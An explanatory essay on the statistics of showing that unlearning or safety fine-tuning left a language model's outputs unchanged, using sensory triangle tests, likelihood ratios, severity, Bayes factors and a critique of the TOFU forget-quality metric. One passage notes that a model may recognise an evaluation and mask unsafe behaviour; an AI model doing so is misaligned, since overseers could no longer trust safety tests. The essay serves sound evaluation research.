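# Does failing to detect a difference show that unlearning or safety fine-tuning left a model's outputs unchanged?

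## What a test for differences can and cannot show

Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or a certain capability. A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numerical weights, and no single weight holds a given fact, so developers can't just find the fact and delete it. To remove a copyrighted novel, somebody's private details or instructions for making a pathogen, a developer could train a new model from scratch without that text, but this is very expensive for a large model. Unlearning is cheaper. The developer picks a *forget set* (the data whose influence should go) and a *retain set* (the data whose influence should stay), then adjusts the existing model until its performance falls on the forget set but holds up on the retain set.

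Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests or otherwise behave more safely. It adjusts the model's weights using examples of good answers or rewards for answers that raters prefer. The weights that produce refusals also produce recipes, translations and Python code, so side effects are a reasonable concern.

Developers tend to make two claims about unlearning and safety fine-tuning. The first is that *the capability is gone*, meaning that on the targeted subject the altered model now matches a *reference model* that never saw the forget set and never had the capability. The second is that *everything else is unchanged*, meaning that on other subjects the altered model still matches the original model, which serves as the reference here. Both are claims that two models are the same, but the usual evidence for them is that a test designed to detect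 a difference didn't detect one.

Food companies have faced this problem for decades. A manufacturer who switches to a cheaper sweetener wants to know whether customers will notice. The standard tool is a *discrimination test*, in which assessors try to tell two products apart and the experimenter compares their scores with what guessing would give. Rogers, Hort and colleagues (2024), in *Discrimination Testing in Sensory Evaluation*, trace the method to the early twentieth century. The method is for slight differences that people might miss, and they add that there is no point in using it on products that obviously differ.

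### The triangle test

The triangle test is the most common version of the sorting type, according to Lawless (2013) in *Quantitative Sensory Analysis*. Each assessor gets three samples labeled with random three-digit codes, two from one product and one from the other, and must pick the odd one out. An assessor who can't tell must guess. Half the assessors get two samples of the old product and one of the new, and the other half get the reverse. The serving order also varies so that assessors can't identify the odd sample by its position. An assessor who perceives no difference still has a one-in-three chance of being right.

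ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2021), the current international standard for the triangle test, extends the method beyond food and drink. To compare two language models, an experimenter sends the same prompt twice to the original model and once to the fine-tuned one (or the other way round), removes anything that names the source, shuffles the three answers and asks assessors to pick the odd one out. The assessors, together called the *panel*, may be human raters or other language models.

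One condition of the triangle test carries over badly to language models. ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Sensory Analysis* (2025), the current triangle-test standard from an American standards body, restricts the method to homogeneous products and recommends another if people can often distinguish two samples of the same product. Two cans from one batch of cola taste alike, but a language model usually generates its words partly at random, so two of its answers to one prompt can differ a good deal. An assessor then faces three different texts and may well pick the wrong one as the odd one out. The panel's score falls towards one third, the rate expected from guessing, even though the models differ systematically, for example in how often they refuse. An experimenter can switch the randomness off, but the test then covers something narrower than what users see. Alternatively,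 the panel can judge pairs as "same" or "different", with some pairs coming from a single model. In this design, which Lawless describes for foods, the experimenter measures how much more often the panel calls a mixed pair different than a pair from one source.

Since some correct answers are luck, the raw score overstates how many people can tell. Christensen, in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, gives the correction that the field uses. Write *p*<sub>d</sub> for the proportion of assessors who truly discriminate and *p*<sub>c</sub> for the expected proportion of correct answers. In a triangle test the discriminators are always right and the rest are right a third of the time, so

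*p*<sub>c</sub> = 1/3 + (2/3) × *p*<sub>d</sub>

and, going backwards from a score, *p*<sub>d</sub> = 1.5 × *p*<sub>c</sub> − 0.5. A panel that gets half its triangles right therefore contains about 25% discriminators, not 50%. Christensen warns that hardly anyone really is a perfect discriminator or a pure guesser. It is more realistic to read *p*<sub>d</sub> as the chance that a given assessor notices the difference on a given occasion. The arithmetic stays the same for a panel in which everyone has the same chance.

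### Thirty assessors and a real difference

A score above one third might mean that people can tell the models apart, or it might come from lucky guesses. To decide, the experimenter starts from the *null hypothesis of no difference*, the assumption that the two things compared do not differ, which the test may reject. Lawless points out that in the triangle test this hypothesis is a mathematical equality, "the proportion correct in the population is one third", which is not the same as "there is no difference". A population of inattentive assessors would satisfy the equality even if the two products were quite different.

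The *p-value* is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. With 30 assessors, guessing yields 10 correct answers on average, 14 or more about 9.0% of the time, and 15 or more about 4.3% of the time. By convention, most researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%, so 15 correct answers count as a significant difference and 14 do not.

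Such a test can go wrong in two ways. It can raise a false alarm, concluding that a perceptible difference exists when none does, or it can miss a real difference. ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2004), an earlier edition of the same standard, calls the probability of a false alarm the alpha-risk. The probability of a miss is the beta-risk. *Power* is one minus the beta-risk, which is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when a difference of a stated size exists. The experimenter sets the alpha-risk directly, by choosing 5%. The beta-risk depends on the size of the panel and the size of the true difference, and the experimenter can run the test without calculating it.

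Suppose that safety fine-tuning has changed a model's answers in a way that 20% of assessors can see. On a panel of 30, about six people see the change and the other 24 guess, about eight of them correctly. That makes 14 correct answers, one fewer than the 15 needed for significance. The expected success rate is 1/3 + (2/3)(0.2) = 46.7%. At that rate, a binomial calculation gives a 42.6% chance of at least 15 correct answers, so the test misses the change 57.4% of the time.

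The most probable score is 14 out of 30, which the guessing correction turns into an estimated *p*<sub>d</sub> of exactly 20%. A researcher with that score could write "the outputs did not differ (p = 0.09)" even though the best estimate from the data is that one person in five can tell the outputs apart.

The same calculation for other sizes of difference, still with 30 assessors and 15 correct answers required:

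| Assessors who can truly tell | Expected correct answers | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 4.3% |
| 10% | 12 | 17.5% |
| 20% | 14 | 42.6% |
| 30% | 16 | 70.9% |
| 50% | 20 | 98.1% |

A panel of this size will almost certainly catch a change that half of all people can see, but it will usually miss one that a tenth can see, even though a tenth of a popular chatbot's users is a large number of people.

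Thirty is not an unfairly small number to use here, since a published teaching example uses 12. *Practical example of the application of the simple triangular test*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, reproduces the example from the 1983 edition of the ISO standard. A manufacturer has changed a formulation and "wishes to know whether the new product will be similar to the old". The panel has 12 assessors, and 8 correct answers count as a difference at the 5% level. The assessors in the example get 8 right, so it doesn't address what a lower score would have meant. The 5% level limits false alarms, but the manufacturer asked about similarity, and a panel this small can easily miss a real difference. If a fifth of people could tell the products apart, the panel would reach 8 correct answers only about 14% of the time. Even if half of people could, it would fall short more than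 a third of the time.

### Failing to reject is not accepting

Sensory scientists therefore hold that failure to reject the null hypothesis is not sufficient reason to accept it. Lawless calls a failure to find a significant difference "weak evidence and often ambiguous", because it can have so many causes. The products may be the same, or the experimenter may have tested too few people or run a sloppy test in which stray variation hid a difference. Castura (2018) says more bluntly, in *Equivalence Tests and Non-inferiority Tests for Sensory Applications*, that no p-value proves the null hypothesis or leads to its acceptance.

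The strength of a "no difference" result also depends on who sits on the panel. Companies often use screened employees with years of tasting practice, reasoning that if these people can't tell two products apart under controlled conditions, ordinary customers won't either. Lawless finds this reasoning good but not conclusive, since every test has some probability of error. An unscreened panel gives much less reassurance, because it is more likely to miss a difference. The same applies to model outputs. If the judges skim, or if the judge is a language model that can't follow the chemistry it is comparing, "no significant difference" may mostly reflect the judges' failure to notice differences.

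People who know the method still mistake a failure to detect a difference for proof that there is none. In *Membrane Dialysis for Partial Dealcoholization of White Wines*, Calvo, Asensio and colleagues (2022) removed some of the alcohol from a Verdejo and used triangle tests to see whether 33 students and professors of oenology could tell it from the original. Fourteen picked the odd glass, short of the 17 needed for significance. Guessing alone would do at least that well about 18% of the time. They concluded that "there are no perceptible differences between the samples", and their abstract adds that only 14 consumers were able to distinguish the wines. Neither claim follows from the result, because guessing would produce about 11 correct answers on average, so the number who truly distinguished the wines was probably nearer four or five than 14, and the 95% confidence interval for the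 proportion of the population who can tell them apart runs from 0 to 34%. They reported that interval and, in the same passage, softened their conclusion to say that any differences must be barely noticeable. But their data are still compatible with a third of drinkers noticing the change.

In the same paper, Calvo and colleagues gave 27 tasters another wine, whose alcohol had been reduced by a different technique. Again 14 were right, which was enough for significance with this smaller panel, so they declared the wine distinguishable from the original, with an interval from 4% to 51%. The intervals for the two wines overlap across most of their length. The data therefore provide little evidence that tasters noticed one treatment more than the other, even though one wine was classed as changed and the other as unchanged.

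An older practice tries to make a null result informative by controlling the risk of missing a difference. ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Sensory Analysis* (2003), a superseded edition of the triangle-test standard, had the experimenter decide in advance what proportion of people who can tell the samples apart would be tolerable, and what risk of missing a larger proportion was acceptable, then look up the panel size in a table. If the panel's score fell below the significance threshold, the experimenter could conclude that the samples were "sufficiently similar". This is better than testing 12 people without controlling the risk of a miss, because a panel of the prescribed size will probably detect a difference if more than the tolerable proportion of people can tell the samples apart.

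Castura uses simulation to show a remaining flaw in the standard's procedure for declaring products similar. The experimenter agrees to tolerate up to 30% discriminators and sets both risks at 5%, for which the standard prescribes 66 assessors. When the true proportion is 10%, well within the limit, the procedure declares the products similar in 71% of 2,500 simulated panels of 66. With 660 assessors, it does so only 2.5% of the time, although the products and the limit are the same. This happens because the test still compares the score with pure guessing, so a larger, more precise panel is more likely to detect a small difference that the experimenter had already agreed to tolerate.

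Poor measurement therefore makes a finding of similarity more likely. Castura also imagines a panel of 25 with three people absent. The other 22 get 10 right, one below their threshold, so the products count as similar. If all 25 had come and got 12 right, the products would have counted as different, although the success rate is barely higher (48% against 45%). A developer who hopes to report that fine-tuning left a model unchanged likewise has an incentive to use few prompts and tired judges, because both make that result more likely.

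To support a claim that products are similar, ASTM International now has the experimenter start by assuming that they differ by a meaningful amount, then test whether the data contradict that assumption. This approach, the idea behind equivalence testing, usually takes a larger panel than a search for differences, and the experimenter must say beforehand how large a difference would be meaningful. ISO's definition of similarity allows perceptible differences if they are so small that the products can be used interchangeably. For a language model, how small that is depends on what people will use it for.

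## When a null result counts as evidence

Sensory scientists consider a failure to find a difference between two products weak evidence that they are the same. On the strictest view, it does not support that conclusion at all. Ronald Fisher, the statistician who named the null hypothesis, explained why with a tasting experiment.

A lady says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. She gets eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and must sort them. There are 70 ways to pick four cups from eight, so someone guessing would sort them perfectly one time in 70. If she gets three of each kind right, the result isn't significant, because someone guessing would do at least that well 17 times in 70. But it doesn't show that she was guessing. Fisher (1956), in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, writes that an experiment may disprove a null hypothesis, which is "never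 proved or established". Her ability might be slight, and a test with any finite number of cups can fail to detect it if it is slight enough. More cups make the experiment more sensitive, which for Fisher means only that it has a better chance of disproving the null hypothesis.

The best case for this strictness comes from medicine. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the calculated requirement was 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting a clinically worthwhile difference. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their 95% confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate. Altman and Bland also cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five found a significant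 effect on deaths, but the pooled data showed a 22% reduction. It would have been wrong to conclude from the other 19 that the drugs didn't work.

But the strict view that no result can count in favour of a null hypothesis oddly implies that a thousand careful tests that find no difference teach us no more than one careless test. Bayesian Spectacles' *This Statement by Sir Ronald Fisher Will Shock You* quotes the statistician Harold Jeffreys complaining that Fisher's null hypothesis is merely "set up like a coconut to stand until it is hit".

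### How much likelier is the result if nothing changed?

On the likelihood view, a result supports whichever hypothesis made it more probable. If there is no difference, a test comes out non-significant with probability 1 − alpha, where alpha is the false-alarm rate. If a difference of a stated size exists, the same thing happens with probability 1 − power. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two:

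likelihood ratio = (1 − alpha) / (1 − power)

With alpha at 5%, this gives the following values. The last column is for someone who initially thought "no difference" and "a difference of the stated size" were equally likely.

| Power against the stated difference | Likelihood ratio for "no difference" | Probability of "no difference" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 50% |
| 43% | 1.7 | 63% |
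| 80% | 4.8 | 83% |
| 90% | 9.5 | 90% |
| 97% | 32 | 97% |

Any sensible test is more likely to reject when there is a difference than when there isn't, so the ratio is above 1 and a null result always gives some support, though the amount varies. The trial of treatments for bleeding veins belongs in the top row, where a null result gives almost no support. The panel of 30 assessors, which had 43% power against a change that a fifth of people can see, belongs in the second row. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, repeats a rule of thumb that a ratio of 8 is moderately strong evidence and 32 is strong.

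The ratio also depends on which difference is being tested for. For that same panel of 30, a non-significant result is about 50 times as likely if there is no difference as it is if half of people can tell the difference, but only 1.2 times as likely as it is if a tenth can. So we can only say how strongly a null result supports sameness relative to a specific alternative.

The formula is also crude because it uses only the fact that the result was non-significant, not the score itself. A score of 10 correct answers out of 30, the number expected from guessing, is 3.0 times as likely if nobody can tell the difference as it is if a fifth of people can. A score of 12 is about equally likely either way. A score of 14 is still non-significant, but it is 3.1 times as likely if a fifth of people can tell the difference as it is if nobody can.

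Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests that turn up no harmful answers. Suppose 520 test prompts produce none. That result is only 1.3 times as likely if the model gives harmful answers to one prompt in 2,000 as it is if the rate is one in 1,000. It is about 14 times as likely at a rate of one in 200 as at one in 100. Clean results are therefore stronger evidence about common harms than about rare ones, and the rare ones include the catastrophes that people worry about most.

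Using more prompts helps, but Kaur shows that using a test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones can help far more. Suppose an attack gets a harmful answer from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. One failed attack is then nine times as likely with the safe model, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts would give in the one-in-1,000 case. If the attack works equally often on both models, its failure is not evidence for either.

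### What the test would have caught

*Statistical significance and its critics* (Mayo and Hand, 2022) rejects likelihood ratios as a measure of evidence because a ratio only ranks two hypotheses, and both may be false. The paper borrows an example in which the top card of a shuffled deck turns out to be the ace of diamonds. That result is 52 times more likely if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds than if the deck is normal, but few people would say that the hypothesis of 52 aces had passed a test.

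Their own requirement is that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a test that probably would have exposed its flaws. They call that probability *severity*. When a test fails to reject, the severity of the claim "the difference is smaller than *d*" is

severity = probability of a score higher than the observed one, if the true difference is *d*

Power is calculated from the significance threshold and is the same for every outcome of an experiment, whereas severity depends on the observed score. If 10 of the 30 assessors are right, the claim "fewer than a fifth of people can tell" has a severity of 90%, because a panel drawn from a population in which a fifth could tell would have scored higher 90% of the time. "Fewer than a tenth can tell" has a severity of 71%. If 14 are right, the severity of "fewer than a fifth" drops to 43%. Mayo and Hand treat a severity under 50% as a poor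 indication of a claim, with the evidence getting stronger as severity rises above that, so a score of 14 supports neither claim.

This seems the most useful of the three views for judging claims about fine-tuned models, because it lets a null result count as evidence and specifies which differences the result counts against. Glymour, in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, objects that severity doesn't converge as samples grow. If the true difference is exactly *d*, severity is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 100% at any sample size, so a researcher who demands 90% will wrongly accept "smaller than *d*" one time in ten, even with more data. But this happens only when the true difference is exactly *d*. With more data, severity approaches 100% if the true difference is below *d* and zero if it is above. Wrongly accepting "smaller than 20%" when the truth is exactly 20%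 is not a serious mistake.

Researchers can check whether a test would have detected an effect by running it on a case where the effect is known to be present. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computation of eight language models and asked each model whether anything had changed. None answered better than chance. To check that the procedure could detect this ability, Ferrara fine-tuned one model to report such alterations and tested it the same way. It correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. This shows that the procedure can detect a strong ability, but not that it would detect a faint one. For that, Ferrara relies on 11,216 paired trials, which limit any advantage over guessing to less than 0.15 percentage points on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

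Some flaws are harder to plant, such as a tendency to mask unsafe behaviour during evaluation. Navaie (2026) warns that a model may do this in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Navaie calls alignment, or keeping an AI system's goals and behaviour acceptable to people, "an evidence-of-absence problem", and wants researchers to treat safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests. If a model can recognise the test and hide the behaviour, the test is unlikely to expose it, so passing is weak evidence however many prompts the testers use.

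### Power calculated after the fact

Many researchers who get a null result try to defend it by calculating the power of their test from the difference they happened to observe. The idea is that a null result from a powerful test is good evidence of no effect. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles in 19 journals that recommended calculating power after the experiment, and showed that this "observed power" adds nothing to the p-value. For a simple one-sided test,

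observed power = 1 − Φ(*z*<sub>α</sub> − *z*<sub>obs</sub>)

where *z*<sub>α</sub> is the threshold for significance, *z*<sub>obs</sub> is the observed result in standard errors and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The threshold is fixed and *z*<sub>obs</sub> also determines the p-value, so each p-value has exactly one observed power. A result right at the threshold has an observed power of 50%, and every non-significant result has less.

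Observed power also ranks null results in the wrong order. A panel with 14 correct answers out of 30 has an observed power of 43%, while a panel with 10 has an observed power of 4%, because its best estimate is that nobody can tell the outputs apart. Judged by observed power, the score of 14 would be better evidence of sameness, since a more powerful test failed to find a difference, even though 14 is closer to significance.

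Power calculated after a study can still be informative. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) points out that the objection applies to power based on the observed effect, and that people wrongly extend it to every calculation made after data collection. According to Error Statistics' *Power and Severity with nonsignificant results*, Jerzy Neyman, one of the inventors of power, used it to work out which differences a null result could rule out. A researcher can sensibly ask what chance the study had of detecting a two-point drop, provided the two-point figure didn't come from the data.

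Hoenig and Heisey think that even this use of a power calculation is misleading. In their example, the observed mean is 2 with a standard error of 1.0255, which is just short of significance. The test had a 97% chance of rejecting the null hypothesis if the true mean was 4, so a mean of 4 seems implausible from the power calculation. Yet the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so a mean of 4 is still compatible with the data. The power calculation is misleading because it doesn't account for how close the result was to significance.

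They recommend simply reporting the confidence interval, which contains the values that the data don't refute. For the panel with 14 correct answers, an exact 95% interval for the share of people who can tell runs from 0 to 49%. For the panel with 10, it runs from 0 to 29%. Both intervals include zero and neither result is significant, but the intervals show how large a change each result leaves open. Mayo and Hand would add intervals at other confidence levels, because a single 95% interval doesn't distinguish values at its edge from values at its centre.

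### Bayes factors and differences too small to matter

A *Bayes factor* is a likelihood ratio whose alternative hypothesis covers a range of possible differences rather than a single one. The researcher weights each difference by how plausible it seemed before the data came in (the *prior*), averages the likelihoods using those weights, and compares the result with the likelihood under no difference. Halsey gives 3 as the conventional threshold for moderate evidence and 10 for strong evidence.

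The Bayes factor depends heavily on the prior. Suppose again that 10 of 30 assessors are right. If the alternative treats every share of discriminators from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, the Bayes factor in favour of no difference is 5.9, which is moderate evidence. If the alternative covers only 0 to 20%, a more realistic range for a light round of fine-tuning, the factor falls to 1.4 and the evidence is inconclusive. The wide prior favours "no difference" because it gives weight to large effects that nobody expected. A developer who wants to report no difference can therefore get a higher Bayes factor by choosing a wider prior, so developers should justify the prior before the test and report the result under more than one.

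The other approach allows for a small difference instead of testing for exactly zero. Before seeing the data, the researcher specifies a *region of practical equivalence*, a range of differences too small to matter. The edge of that region is the *equivalence margin*, the largest difference that would still count as "unchanged". The researcher then checks whether all the plausible values fall inside the region. In the Bayesian version, the researcher combines the prior with the data to get an interval that contains the true difference with 95% probability. If the whole interval lies inside the region, the researcher can treat the difference as negligible.

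Here the answer depends on the bounds as well as the prior. With 10 correct answers out of 30 and the wide prior, there is an 86% probability that fewer than a fifth of people can tell the difference and a 54% probability that fewer than a tenth can. Neither probability reaches 95%, even though guessing would produce the same score on average, because 30 assessors are too few. In an example about the heart rates of deer, Halsey justifies the bounds by measurement error, which makes differences under 10 beats a minute too small to mean anything. For a language model, the bounds have to be justified by how a change would affect its users.

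*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which studies how narrow training can make a language model misbehave broadly, uses a non-Bayesian version of this rule. It sets a band of 0.4 standard deviations either side of zero before the experiment and reports a "bounded absence" only if the 95% confidence interval fits inside the band. In one experiment the interval was too wide for the bound set there, and the paper concludes that the measurement establishes neither the effect nor its absence. Papers rarely say this, but it is useful because any comparison can be inconclusive, and readers can't tell from a bare "no significant difference" whether it was.

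### Can the difference be exactly zero?

Another reason to ask about size is that fine-tuning and unlearning almost inevitably shift some of the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, if only in the sixth decimal place. They change the weights from which the model calculates those probabilities. With enough data from the affected prompts, a test of exact equality will therefore reject the null hypothesis. Detecting a change that 1% of people can see, with 90% power, would take about 43,000 triangle tests, which is too many for human tasters but feasible for a language-model judge. On this argument, the developer already knows before the test that the null hypothesis is false, so failing to reject it shows mainly that the sample was small.

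This also makes the likelihood ratios above less useful. If exact sameness had almost no chance of being true, it still has almost no chance after its odds are multiplied by 9.5. It is more useful to estimate how large the difference is, because what matters is whether it is negligible or substantial.

The argument is about output distributions as a whole, and a particular measure can still show exactly zero difference. If an experimenter switches off random sampling, so that the model always picks its most probable word, small shifts in probability may leave every answer on a test unchanged. In Ferrara's study, one model gave the same yes-or-no answer on every scorable trial, so the null hypothesis of no difference between altered and unaltered runs was exactly true of its answers. It was false of the model's stated confidence, which separated the two kinds of run with a score of 0.647,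 where 0.5 is chance.

Sometimes the claim is that two models' outputs have exactly the same distribution. A company that sells online access to a named model is supposed to be running that model, but a customer may suspect a cheaper substitute. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) provides a statistical test of whether the service's outputs and the reference model's come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis could well be true here, since an honest provider hasn't changed any weights, so rejecting it is informative.

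However, a failure to reject is no more conclusive than before. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this test to three unofficial resellers. On mathematics and science questions, the test detected differences between one reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 and the official ones. The paper warns that finding no difference doesn't certify that a reseller is serving the official model. A modest sample would probably be enough to detect a much weaker substitute, but it might miss a lightly compressed copy of the right model.

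An auditor can check for exact sameness better with more information than text samples. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts tests of distributions with checks that use a shared random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. An auditor who knows the seed can rerun the reference model and compare the answers word by word, allowing for small rounding differences between computers. An auditor who has both sets of weights can compare the files directly, without statistics.

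None of this supports a claim that a model is exactly the same after fine-tuning, because the developer has changed the weights on purpose. The most ambitious goal in unlearning is a model identical to one that never saw the forget set, but training involves chance, so even two models retrained without that data differ from each other.

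## Unlearning scores that treat a high p-value as success

An unlearned model cannot exactly match a model retrained without the forget set, so researchers measure how close it comes. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this with a score called *forget quality*, which papers still report in 2026. The score is the p-value from a test for differences between the two models, and a higher p-value counts as better unlearning. Developers who optimise for it are therefore trying to get a non-significant result.

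### How forget quality works

The benchmark compares the unlearned model with a *retain-only model*, which has had the same training minus the forget set. Almost nobody can afford to build one for a large commercial model, so Maini and colleagues used facts that no existing model could have been trained on. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with birthplaces, parents' jobs and book titles, and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They then fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 2 and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs. To get a retain-only model, they repeated the fine-tuning without the authors to be forgotten. The three forget sets cover 2, 10 and 20 authors (40, 200 and 400 questions).

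Marking the unlearned model's answers right or wrong would miss a lot, because a model can refuse to answer and still hold the fact. The benchmark instead uses a *truth ratio*, which compares how probable the model finds wrong answers with how probable it finds the right one. One question asks what genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, in a sentence that GPT-4 has reworded because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the original wording. GPT-4 also wrote five wrong answers in the same form, such as one naming romance. For each question,

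truth ratio = average of *P*(wrong answer)<sup>1/length</sup> ÷ *P*(reworded right answer)<sup>1/length</sup>

where *P* is the probability that the model assigns to an answer and length is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in it. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into an average per token, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. If a model averages 0.6 per token on the right answer and 0.15 on the wrong ones, the truth ratio is 0.25. A model that has never heard of Montenegro has little reason to prefer historical fiction to romance, so its ratio should be nearer 1.

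Each model now has one truth ratio per question. Plotting the share of a model's ratios that fall at or below each value gives a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest vertical gap, *D*, between the two models' curves. A *D* of 0.2 might mean that 70% of one model's ratios fall at or below some value but only 50% of the other's do. The null hypothesis is that both sets of ratios are random draws from the same distribution, and the p-value for *D* is the unlearned model's forget quality.

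Maini and colleagues interpret a high p-value, and so a failure to reject the hypothesis that the two distributions are the same, as "indicating strong forgetting". They also call the score a measure of confidence that the distributions are the same. But a p-value can't measure that, because it is calculated on the assumption that they are.

Later work used this reading as a pass mark. In *DP2Unlearning*, Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025) first train a model under privacy protections that limit what it can learn about any one record. When a deletion request arrives, they go back to that model and fine-tune it on the remaining data. They count a forget quality of 0.05 or more as good forgetting, and they wrongly define the p-value as the probability that the two samples come from the same distribution. When a rival method scores below 0.05, they write that it doesn't achieve "statistically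 significant forgetting", although a significant result in this test counts as failure. They defend the 0.05 threshold by citing the 4,000 items in the dataset, but the test uses only the forget-set questions, which number at most 400.

### More questions, lower scores

The formula that Maini and colleagues give for the test makes the problem easy to see. With *n* questions for each model, the test rejects at level α when

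*D* > √(−½ ln(α/2)) × √(2/*n*)

The p-value is the smallest α at which the test still rejects. Solving for it gives

*p* ≈ 2 exp(−*n* *D*²)

The number of questions is in the exponent, so the same gap gets a very different score when that number changes. The table shows this effect at the benchmark's three sizes.

| Questions | Score for a gap of 0.2 | Largest gap that scores at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
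| 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 |

An unlearned model whose curve is 0.2 away from the retain-only model's passes comfortably with 40 questions and fails badly with 400. The p-value cutoff of 0.05 therefore works like an equivalence margin that nobody chose and that shrinks as the number of questions grows. Castura found the same flaw in the older procedure for testing whether foods are similar.

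The effect appears in published results. For a fixed number of questions, *D* can take only certain values, so a reader can calculate the gap from a published p-value. The table shows these gaps for three versions of Llama 2, calculated with the exact form of the test. The largest forget set has 400 questions, but its published p-values fit the exact test only if each model answered 300 of them.

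| Llama 2 compared with a retain-only model | 40 questions | 200 questions | 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on all 200 authors, nothing unlearned | gap 0.45, score 0.0005 | gap 0.405, score 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | gap 0.38, score 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Never fine-tuned on any of the authors | gap 0.25, score 0.165 | gap 0.145, score 0.030 | gap 0.147, score 0.003 |
| After DP2Unlearning | gap 0.075, score 0.9999 | gap 0.06, score 0.866 | gap 0.09, score 0.176 |

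The model in the first row forgot nothing. Its gap shrinks slightly from left to right, while its score falls by more than 15 orders of magnitude. The model in the second row was never trained on the invented authors. Its score is best where its gap is widest, and between 200 and 300 questions the score drops tenfold while the gap hardly changes. Maini and colleagues included this model as a check on their metric, expecting high p-values, and they write that the test can't distinguish it from the retain-only models, but two of its three scores are below 0.05. The test may well have detected a real difference, since this model wasn't trained on the other invented authors either, but that difference can't be leftover knowledge of the forget set.

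Al Mahmud and colleagues noticed that their method's score fell on the largest forget set even though the unlearned model's answers still looked like the retain-only model's. They suggested that a larger model might intensify small local differences between the distributions, and that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test handles such differences poorly. The number of questions explains much of the fall. The gap of 0.09 scored 0.18, but it would have scored about 0.39 with 200 questions and about 0.99 with 40. Among the other measures they calculated, which depend less directly on the number of questions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence stayed between 0.007 and 0.0082 across the three forget sets.

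The same problem affects the common conclusion that unlearning gets harder as the forget set grows. Forget quality would fall on larger sets even if the method worked equally well on all of them, though unlearning may well get harder too.

### How large a difference could a pass conceal?

So far *D* has been the gap between the curves for the questions the researchers asked. If a developer only wants the model to forget those 40 questions and answers, *D* is known exactly and a significance test adds nothing. But Maini and colleagues want the model to forget everything about an author, however the question is put. For that purpose, the 40 questions are a small sample of those somebody could ask.

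A standard result in probability, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, limits how far a curve based on *n* random draws can stray from the true one. The chance that it strays by more than ε anywhere is at most 2 exp(−2*n*ε²). Allowing each of the two curves a 2.5% chance of straying further gives, with at least 95% confidence,

true gap ≤ *D* + 2 √(ln 80 / 2*n*)

The second term is 0.47 for 40 questions, 0.21 for 200 and 0.15 for 400. So even if the two curves were identical on 40 questions, this bound would allow a true gap of 0.47, which is more than the 0.45 measured for the model that had forgotten nothing. The bound is cautious because it allows for both curves being off by the maximum amount in opposite directions. A rougher calculation, in which the errors partly cancel, allows a gap of about 0.3 with 40 questions and 0.1 with 400.

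Both calculations assume that the questions are independent draws, which is generous because the 40 questions in the smallest set cover only two authors, 20 each. If a model has forgotten one author thoroughly and the other hardly at all, its answers reveal little about how it would do with a third.

### The same questions for both models

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also assumes that the two models' truth ratios are independent, but they aren't, because both models answer the same questions. Some questions have a right answer whose wording is likely under any language model, and others have a wrong answer like that, so the two models' ratios tend to be high or low on the same questions. This makes the two curves more alike than they would be for independent samples, which raises the p-value.

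Because both models answer the same questions, a benchmark could compare them question by question, which would be more sensitive. Forget quality discards this pairing. If one model had a low truth ratio on the first 20 questions and a high one on the last 20, and the other model had the reverse, the two curves could be identical and the score would be a perfect 1, even though the models' truth ratios differed on every question.

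Even with independent samples, a ranking of high scores would mean little. When the null hypothesis is true, a p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A perfect unlearning method would score below 0.05 about one time in 20, and it would be as likely to score near 0.6 as near 0.9, so the difference between those two scores would be due to chance.

The shared questions seem to push the p-values towards 1. Maini and colleagues compared three retain-only models with one another, on both retained and forgotten authors, and all six p-values fell between 0.76 and 0.99. If the samples were independent and the models equivalent, most of them should have been lower. The six comparisons reuse the same three models, so they aren't independent evidence, but shared questions would produce this pattern. Maini and colleagues took the high values to confirm that the test recognises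 similar models. The values may equally mean that the test rejects less often than its nominal 5%, which would let a model pass more easily than the threshold implies.

### Gaps without a direction

*D* measures how far apart two curves are, but not which side the unlearned model is on. With 40 questions, a copy of Llama 2 with random weights, which can't produce a sentence, got a forget quality of 0.0005, the same score as the copy that remembered every author. Maini and colleagues interpret a low p-value as a privacy leak, but it can also mean that the unlearning went too far and wrecked the model.

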